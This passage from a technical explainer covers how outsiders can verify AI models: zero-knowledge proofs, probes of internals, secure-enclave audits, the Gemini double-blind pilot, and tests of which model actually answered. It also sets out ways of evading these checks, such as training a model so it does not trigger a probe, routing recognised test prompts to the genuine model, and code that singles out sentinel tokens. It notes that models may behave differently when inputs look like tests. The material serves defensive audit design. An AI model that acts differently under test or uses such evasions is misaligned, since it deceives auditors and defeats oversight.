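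Even with new questions, the auditor's calculation holds only for questions from the same source as the test questions. Although a bank can draw a fair sample of its loan applications, nobody can fairly sample what people will ask a chatbot next year, especially if some of them are trying to make it misbehave.

Random tests can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 10,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could fail about 300 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests.

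A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Theoretical work has shown that some hidden behaviours can go undetected by every practical test of a model's answers. A proof does not help detect these behaviours, because the model really did give the answers in the test.

Proofs of training fill some of these gaps by showing the auditor how the company made the model. But the company still chooses the training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. New test questions do not solve this problem. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people in a dataset could sign their own records, so that the company could prove it had not invented or altered them, but they leave the design of an efficient system to future work.

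### Examining the inside of a model under proof

An auditor who has the weights can watch the model's internal values as it works, train it a little further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge, and follow up immediately on anything odd. With a proof, the auditor learns only the answers to questions they thought to ask, but the company does not have to trust them with its weights, and anyone can check the result later. A commitment also helps when the auditor has direct access, because otherwise they can't be sure the copy they examined is the one in use.

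ZkAudit can prove the results of examining a model's internals, because its function F takes the weights as an input. South and colleagues tried something close to this with a generator that turns points in an internal space of numbers into pictures of faces. They proved which picture the generator produces from a given point. An inspector could request proofs for many points to see whether the generator makes undesirable images or groups faces by race. Each proof took 142 seconds for a generator with about a million weights, so a grid of 10,000 points would take 16 days on one machine.

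For a language model, F could include a probe, a small program that checks the internal values for a certain pattern, such as one that tends to appear when the model outputs something it represents as false. A simple probe multiplies each of a layer's 4,096 values by a corresponding fixed number and adds up the results. The proof of an answer already covers the layer's values, so the probe would add very little computation. The company could then prove, for instance, that the probe detected the pattern for 3 of 1,000 answers, without revealing the internal values.

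Building the probe is harder. Researchers usually build one from a model's internal values on many examples, and here only the company can see those values. The company could build the probe itself, following the auditor's instructions and proving each step, or give the auditor some of the values, which would reveal something about the weights. If the company knew the probe before committing to the model, it could also train the model not to trigger it.

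Further training can also run under proof, as in ZkAudit's first stage, but the company must compute a training proof for it. The auditor can follow up on surprising results, but only slowly. A round of 1,000 questions that takes about a minute with direct access would take over an hour at FlashProve's speed, and each time the auditor would have to write a new function and get the company to agree to it. Each result also reveals a little more about the model, so a long investigation could give away much of what the company wanted to keep secret.

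## Attestable Audits: testing a model inside secure hardware

A secure enclave can run a round of 1,000 test questions in little more than a minute and release only the score, while the same round can take over an hour with zero-knowledge proofs. The company and the auditor do not have to trust each other, but both must trust the chip's maker and whoever physically controls the machine.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a protocol for such tests and built a prototype.

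### The chip's key and its signed report

The auditor may be far from the machine and needs evidence that it is a real enclave running the agreed program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this evidence depends on secret numbers the maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

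When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software before running it, first the firmware, then the operating system, then the test program. Changing one line of code in any layer changes that layer's hash. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the signed list is the attestation.

The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has examined. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it has just sent, so that the host cannot reuse an old attestation. To match the hashes to the published source code, the auditor must be able to compile that code into a bit-for-bit identical file. Without such a reproducible build, the auditor knows that the machine is running some fixed program, but not which one.

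The attestation also includes a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated. The matching private key never leaves the enclave, so only the enclave can decrypt data encrypted with the public key.

### The audit, step by step

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that will mark the answers. The company sees neither.
2. A new enclave starts and publishes an attestation of its software and its public key.
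3. The company checks the attestation, encrypts its weights for the enclave and sends them. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking code.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, and signs an attestation that links both hashes to the score.
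6. It publishes the score and the attestation in a public log, then shuts down.

The hash of the weights works as a commitment. When the company later sells access to the model, it loads the weights into another enclave, which hashes them and shuts down if the result does not match the logged hash. A hospital sends this enclave an encrypted question and receives the answer with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the hospital can show the attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Each session starts in a new enclave with empty memory, so one customer's questions cannot appear in another's answers.

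Since the company cannot inspect the marking code, it might worry that the code will leak the model's weights through the result. If the result is the number of correct answers to 500 questions, it has 501 possible values and carries less than 9 bits. A thousand such audits could reveal at most about 9,000 bits of a model that takes up billions. But this limit holds only if the enclave's software, which the company can inspect, blocks any longer output.

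Some models are too large for the enclave. The protocol therefore has an optional first stage, in which an enclave compresses the weights by storing them at lower precision and attests that the compressed model came from the original. The score applies to the compressed model, which can behave differently from the original.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype used Amazon Web Services (AWS) enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (documents to summarise), and ToxicChat (chat messages, including some meant to provoke toxic replies).

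| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

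*Results that Schnabl and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B. The GPU was an Nvidia L40S without an enclave.*

The enclave itself slowed the processor by only about 10%. The price per token more than doubled because the enclave used only four of the rented machine's eight cores. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. At these speeds, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, takes nearly three hours in the enclave and about a minute and a half on the GPU.

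Based on the prices in the paper's table, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7, but that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

The small score differences between the first three columns come from random token sampling. The GPU version did better on two of the benchmarks because it had more precise weights and could take in longer texts. Compressing a model to fit inside an enclave can make its answers worse, but running it there does not.

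### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The non-profit OpenMined had already tried GPU enclaves in 2024, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Andrew Trask, the lead author, had trained an encrypted classifier of film reviews in 2017.

The pilot was tiny and used nothing secret. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on a rented Microsoft machine with an AMD processor and one Nvidia H100. Each side first published a mock version of its data in the same format, so a researcher could write the test without seeing the real data. Both sides then read and approved all the code.

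The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot was therefore mainly a test of procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a report on outside assessment of AI companies, said such methods still needed large efficiency gains to work for the most advanced models.

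Seven months later, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not publish, on one H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used reserve prompts, which no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

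Companies may also want to hide some of the code that runs their models, but an auditor has to know that this code will not copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and Messing's team proposes letting the company black out the secret parts while software in the enclave confirms that they call only approved functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere.

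Gemini did not meet this standard. Its code combined open-source functions with Google's own, which would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. In addition, Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The pilot showed that two organisations can test a commercial model this way, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design requires.

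NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use its software, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### The overhead on Nvidia GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues' estimate of a fivefold overhead was too high. When an enclave covers both the CPU and the GPU, the GPU computes at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data sent between the chips.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces much of the slowdown to the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. One widely used server program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so protection adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. In a synthetic test, recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it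 as a single command cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in the slowdown appearing small. The browser developer Mozilla found a larger slowdown on the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) gives throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but these are percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of the unprotected speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

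| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% |
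| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

*Loss compared with the same hardware without protection. Nvidia's figures are from *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.*

The highest overhead in the table is about 1.6, compared with 72 for FlashProve's proofs and thousands for homomorphic encryption.

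An audit may lose more speed than a chatbot, because test answers are often short. With eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer, compared with 1% to 4% when it wrote 2,048. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows the model most while it reads the question, and a long answer spreads this delay over more tokens. Sending many questions at once does not remove the delay, though it can help on a single GPU, which has no such traffic to encrypt. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on one H200 that the overhead was high for small batches and short inputs, and fell as they grew.

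Model size is a more serious limit. Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems extend the protection over at most eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two. If a model is spread over several servers, the protection blocks the fastest way of moving data between their GPUs. Nvidia's newer Rubin systems extend encryption to a whole rack, according to VentureBeat.

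### Services that offer attestation

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out machines with enclaves and give their business customers attestations. Apple has brought the method to ordinary users with *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) lists Apple's three main promises: it does not keep users' data after answering, nobody can trace a request to a particular user, and outsiders can check these guarantees.

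In a 2024 statement quoted by ComputerBase, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version of its server software. The user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running software on Apple's public list. Apple therefore cannot secretly use an unlisted version to record one person's questions.

Researchers can inspect each release, check that the public log is consistent, and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Apple has published source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the compiled program for the rest.

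The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign it. Attestation helps a good deal against outside intruders, but users still have to trust Apple not to misuse the keys. More companies may now be involved. In June 2026, a developer on Apple's forum cited reports that the service had expanded to Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres, and asked how users could find out where Apple had processed a request (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*).

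Attestation is also hard to use. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 84% of organisations reported difficulty validating attestations. An attestation protects users only if someone checks it, so most users will depend on a device or an independent body to check it for them. And an attestation of the software does not show whether the model passed an audit, unless the service also publishes a link between the attestation and the audit, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

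### The chip maker, its keys and its firmware

A protected GPU also needs a protected CPU from Intel or AMD, so the auditor has to trust at least two chip makers. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's GPU has a key fused into it and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. If a maker certified a false key or let its signing keys leak, every attestation that depends on those keys would be worthless, and the auditor could not tell from the attestation itself.

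The lowest layers of firmware are closed source, so the auditor cannot rebuild them to check their hashes. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that Nvidia has open-sourced only one component of its GPU protection, and the paper's account of some of the others relies on inference. Google got further when it reviewed Intel's enclave software, but some of the source code was unavailable and the review did not cover side channels.

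Trask and Messing's team says that every customer gets the same firmware, so a host cannot use a special version against one victim. The attestation also includes the firmware's version number, which lets the auditor refuse old versions with known faults. Makers do find such faults. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for instance, announces a firmware fix for some of its server processors.

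Intel leaves part of the protection to whoever writes the program inside the enclave. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that these programs can prevent certain side-channel leaks by following its guidelines. An auditor therefore has to examine how the program handles secret data as well as what it computes.

### When the host is the company under audit

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated the protections of current enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*.

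AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because it never promised to protect against physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD did release a fix in December 2025 for a different problem that also requires physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Nvidia's white paper treats locked data centres and vetted technicians as a separate layer of security. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against.

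The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A hospital that rents a machine mainly needs protection from intruders and curious employees, and few of them can get to the hardware unobserved. The cloud provider can get to it, but reading one customer's data would put its whole business at risk.

If the company under test owns the machine, it has unlimited time with the hardware, skilled staff and a strong reason to cheat. If it could read the questions, it could prepare its next model for them, and the auditor might never find out. With a signing key, it could produce attestations for tests it had never run. Zero-knowledge proofs do not have this weakness. Two governments inspecting each other's AI would have to expect even more determined attempts to cheat.

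Trask and Messing's team argues that a host and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, but that is true only if the host cannot defeat the hardware on its own. Schnabl and colleagues likewise rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, which is more than Intel and AMD promise for their chips. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the data centre and verified the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but AVERI has to rely partly on Google's reputation to be confident that it did not.

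An auditor could insist on running the test in a third party's data centre, under cameras and with both sides' staff present. Each chip has its own key, so the auditor could also reject attestations from machines anywhere else. This would work for a test that lasts a day, but the company will probably serve its customers from its own data centres for years, and those customers would still receive attestations from machines the company controls.

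Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers. This makes a false result harder to produce but makes a leak of the audit questions more likely. Suppose the company has an independent 5% chance of defeating each of three enclaves. It would have to defeat all three to fake matching attestations, and its chance of doing so is 1 in 8,000. It could read the questions by defeating any one of them, and its chance of defeating at least one is about 14%. The auditor could instead use one enclave and demand zero-knowledge proofs for a few randomly chosen answers, though the company would have to see those questions to make the proofs.

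## Cheaper checks on which model answered

A hospital that suspects a company of swapping models may not need a proof. If someone it trusts has the weights, that person can rerun the model on a random sample of past questions and compare the answers. Rerunning an answer takes no more computation than producing it did, while a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much.

### Rerunning a random sample

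Suppose a company uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, and a checker reruns 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 came from the cheaper model is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the checker has about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that did. The total number of answers doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking a large company needs no more reruns than checking a small one.

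Catching rarer cheating requires a larger sample. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 reruns have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its work. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with 6,000 tokens per question-and-answer pair, the reruns take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 would finish them in less than three hours at the speed assumed in the Llama estimates.

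Rereading a finished answer in a single pass is also faster than writing it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that rereading processes three to five times as many tokens per second. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the work being checked. The project pays for valid batches and penalises invalid ones, and the computers' owners don't know which batches it will check.

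Sampling catches habitual cheating, but it will probably miss a company that substitutes a single important answer. Proofs that cover only part of a computation have the same limit. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves three randomly chosen pieces out of 161 for a model with 70 billion weights, so it has about a 2% chance of covering one particular faulty piece. Rerunning also requires showing the questions to the checker, which patient confidentiality may forbid.

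These figures assume that the checker recognises every substitute. This is difficult because two runs of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Why honest runs differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and on a GPU that order varies with the chip type, the software version and the number of requests it is handling together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a version of Qwen3 gave 80 different answers to one question asked 1,000 times, even though it always chose its top-scoring token. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same model, input and random seed can give different outputs on different GPUs.

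Cankaya found that most of these differences are predictable. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, the software, the weight format, the division of work among GPUs and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software let parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced a small model's computation on several types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit.

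A checker could therefore demand an exact match if the company recorded its set-up and, for each step, the number of simultaneous requests. Without these records, the checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as it answers. The last layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. TOPLOC uses one token in every 32 and keeps only the 128 largest numbers in its list, because rounding affects the small ones most. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the complete lists.

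The checker runs the model over the question and answer, recomputes the same 128 numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. A computer stores a number in two parts, an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its leading digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

In tests across different GPUs and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents, while runs of a different model differed in at least 125. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose some of the limits after looking at the same results, which makes this weaker evidence of its accuracy. For a model with 13 billion weights, the company took 0.26 milliseconds per token to create the fingerprint, and checking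 it took 81 milliseconds.

TOPLOC may miss slight fine-tuning, small changes to a prompt, or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. It also cannot show which model wrote the text. A company can generate the answer with a small model, run the advertised model over it once to make the fingerprint, and pass the check. This costs more than using the small model alone but less than generating the answer with the advertised model.

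### DiFR's shared random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues address this gap by checking how the company chose each token. Many programs add a random number to each possible token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the checker can repeat the choice if both sides use the same seed. More than 98% of tokens then match.

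For the rest, DiFR measures how close the choice was. If the checker's totals for two tokens are 7.31 and 7.30 and the company picked the second, rounding could explain it, but it probably couldn't if the totals were 7.31 and 5.30. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens, and the company does not have to store anything extra.

With about 300 tokens, DiFR separated models with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit originals almost perfectly. It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, in which the company stored the model's cached keys and values at 8 bits. When the tolerance had to cover several hardware set-ups, the standard test could not reliably tell whether one Qwen model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the choice of token is.)

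A second version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal values into a few numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. In the hardest test, where the two sides used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach the same accuracy as TOPLOC did with 32. But like TOPLOC, it can't confirm that the claimed model wrote the text.

The seed-based check requires the company to accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens. If the company doesn't do this, customers can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. That finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could use the real model for these requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

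### Tests that need only the text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Suppose that, on average, two trusted answers agree at 20 positions, two service answers agree at 22, and a trusted answer and a service answer agree at 15. The test computes 20 + 22 − 2 · 15 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. The test repeats the calculation with two sets of trusted answers to find out how large a result chance alone can produce.

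With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected changes such as compressed weights with a median probability of 77.4%. It almost always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. Some of the flagged services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original as much as a different model's would have.

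A company that substitutes another model for only some answers is much harder to catch, especially if the test must also allow for legitimate differences in settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that under these conditions Model Equality Testing, using 200 requests, never detected substitution at a 10% rate.

API-TAIL uses the advertised model's weights to measure how surprising each answer would be if it came from that model. It first adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents and used two to eight minutes of GPU time. However, in one setting it never detected a 10% substitution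 by the previous version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

The number of queries needed also depends on the prompts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one type of prompt exposed a 4-bit copy of a small model in 42% of its answers. If the company substitutes the copy 10% of the time, each query has a 4.2% chance of exposing it, and about 72 queries give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. Another type of prompt exposed the copy only 6% of the time, about as often as the test raised false alarms.

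Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, help to identify a model by asking it about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it makes consistent mistakes. Their test caught all 155 model substitutions they tried on 16 services, with no false alarms. An outside auditor doesn't need the model's weights, only reference answers from a trusted source. Once those exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

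A service can pass such a test and still use a different model for other requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that Model Equality Testing covers only the samples it examines. A company that recognises the test prompts can also send just those to the genuine model.

### Hiding the test inside a private question

If the company cannot read the question, it cannot recognise a test in this way. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this idea to add a check to private inference, where the customer's question is already encrypted or split into secret shares. Their first protocol works as follows:

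1. A trusted party runs the genuine model on many random three-token sequences and publishes the scores it gives.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences and inserts its tokens, called sentinels, at random places in the question.
3. The customer edits the attention mask, a table of 0s and 1s that controls which tokens can affect which. The sentinels can affect one another but not the question, and the question cannot affect them.
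4. The company runs the model on the protected question and mask, and returns protected scores for every position.
5. The customer unlocks the scores and compares those of the sentinels with the published ones. If they match, the customer uses the other scores to choose the next token.

The sentinels therefore leave the answer unchanged, and their scores should be the same for every question. Pal and colleagues tested how well these scores identify a model, using three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion. To compare two sets of scores, they added up the differences over the whole vocabulary.

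| Difference between the two runs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 4 | 11 |
| One step of fine-tuning on one text | 471 | 1,090 |
| Slightly simplified weight tables | 833 | 7,223 |
| 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

*Total difference in scores for three sentinels. The first row gives the largest difference found and the others the smallest.*

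Pal and colleagues recommend a rejection threshold of 15 to 20, which would catch every substitute in the table. But these figures come from ordinary runs, and private inference often approximates softmax and similar functions, which could shift the correct model's scores by more than 20. The trusted party may therefore have to use the same approximations when preparing the published scores.

In MPC, the servers can see where each token is but not what it is. For a 100-token question with three sentinels added, they have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. If they instead skip one of the 103 tokens at random, there is a 97% chance that it isn't a sentinel. But they have to repeat this for every new token of the answer, and after 100 tokens their chance of escaping detection falls to about 13%. If they skip half the tokens, they have only a one in eight chance of escaping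 detection each time.

The second protocol is meant to stop this. The customer picks one of 100 secret noise patterns and mixes it into every token of the question except the sentinels. A small trained program then tries to identify the pattern from the model's final internal values at each position. If the servers skipped a token, the program should have only a 1 in 100 chance of identifying the pattern at that position. In tests on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the noise did not make the model worse at predicting text, and the program identified the pattern about 99% of the time.

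That accuracy is too low for the rule as written, which requires a correct result at every position. If errors are independent, an honest company passes on a 128-token question with probability 0.99^128, or about 28%. The customer would have to allow a few errors, which would also let a dishonest company skip a few tokens.

A more basic weakness is that a program can act on data that encryption hides from the people running it, as an AI in Christiano's box can. The protected mask marks the sentinels, so a dishonest company could write a program that uses the mask to pick them out, runs the genuine model on those three tokens and a cheaper model on the question, and then puts the results back in order. Pal and colleagues argue that the company cannot treat the sentinels differently because it cannot tell which tokens they are, but this program would treat them differently without the company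 ever learning where they were. The noise might not prevent this either, since the company could train the cheaper model to carry the pattern through to its output. The tests in the paper cover ready-made substitutes such as compressed models, which are much easier to use than such a program.

The protocols also assume that the weights are public, that the trusted party prepares the scores and the noise programs honestly, and that the MPC servers do not all pool their shares. Under these assumptions, the protocols can catch servers that run the wrong model, which protocols for honest-but-curious parties do not guard against.

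### What the private check costs

Three sentinels add only about 2% to a 128-token question, so nearly all the overhead comes from the private inference. The second protocol, using the two-server MPC system Sigma, took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B on A100 hardware. A proof with zkLLM took 369.7 seconds. For 100 tokens, the protocol took about 38 minutes and zkLLM took about 10 hours.

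The check therefore adds little computation for someone who already wants private inference, but a lot for someone who only wants to know which model answered. An unprotected A100 would need roughly 10 milliseconds for the first token, so the private version is about 2,000 times slower. zkLLM is also no longer the right comparison, because Sable and FlashProve appeared nine months after the paper and have overheads of 41 to 94. Unlike the private check, though, they do not hide the question from the company.

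An enclave would hide the question with much less overhead. Sentinels could then give the customer some evidence of which model answered, even if the chip's maker had signed a false attestation, but anyone who could read the enclave's memory would see the sentinels.

### When the weights are secret

| Method | Who needs the weights, besides the company | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The checker | Rare substitutions |
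| TOPLOC | The checker | Text written by a smaller model, slight fine-tuning |
| DiFR with a shared seed | The checker | Small changes in settings |
| Model Equality Testing | Whoever supplies the trusted answers | Substitution in a small share of answers |
| API-TAIL | The checker | A closely related older version |
| KBF | Nobody, given trusted reference answers | Substitution well below 15% of answers |
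| Sentinels with noise | Whoever prepares the scores and noise programs | A program built to pick out the sentinels |

*All the methods can detect a company that regularly substitutes a very different model.*

For a closed model, the company can give the weights to an auditor it trusts, or use a method that reveals only a little of the model at a time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to its weights and to every intermediate value of a run, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. The revealed values take up about 3 megabytes, and the revealed weights about the same. The customer doesn't need a copy of the model, but every check reveals a few more of its weights. The method also relies on different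 models having clearly different internal values, which has been observed in the models tested so far but isn't mathematically guaranteed.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation only for randomly chosen requests, so the company can keep its weights secret without proving every answer. Its tests include swapping a Llama model with 70 billion weights for one with 8 billion. They don't include swaps between models that use only some of their weights for each token, because the larger ones were too expensive to run.

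## Verifying an international agreement on AI training and use

A government that limits its own AI under a treaty falls behind if a rival secretly ignores the limits. Each side would therefore want to check the other's data centres, but would refuse to reveal its own weights, training data or users' questions. Each would also have to expect the other to tamper with chips, software and measuring devices, because a government can enlist its chip makers and intelligence agencies.

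*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a country has trained a model that breaks agreed rules. The rules might limit the amount of computation, ban certain training data, or cap a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. The scheme covers only very large training runs on data-centre chips and does not apply to personal computers.

### Snapshots and sampled chips

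A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights among many chips, which update them throughout training. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies its share of the weights to the developer's storage. The software also hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the developer cannot alter it. The moments are random because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each copy.

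Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The hashes work as commitments, so the developer must produce matching weights and show which training run they came from.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, which Shavit estimates is enough to train a model with a trillion weights. A randomly chosen chip has a 4.03% chance of being one of the 4,030. If it is, and it records an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, it has a 95% chance (1 − e^(−0.1·30)) of having recorded at least one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 59 inspections spread over the year have a 90% chance of finding some. A run the size of GPT-3's would need only ten of these chips, and the same chance of catching it would require about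 24,300 inspections.

A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the chip recorded it after the run had passed the limit. Shavit therefore calculates the odds for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with possible AI counterparts.

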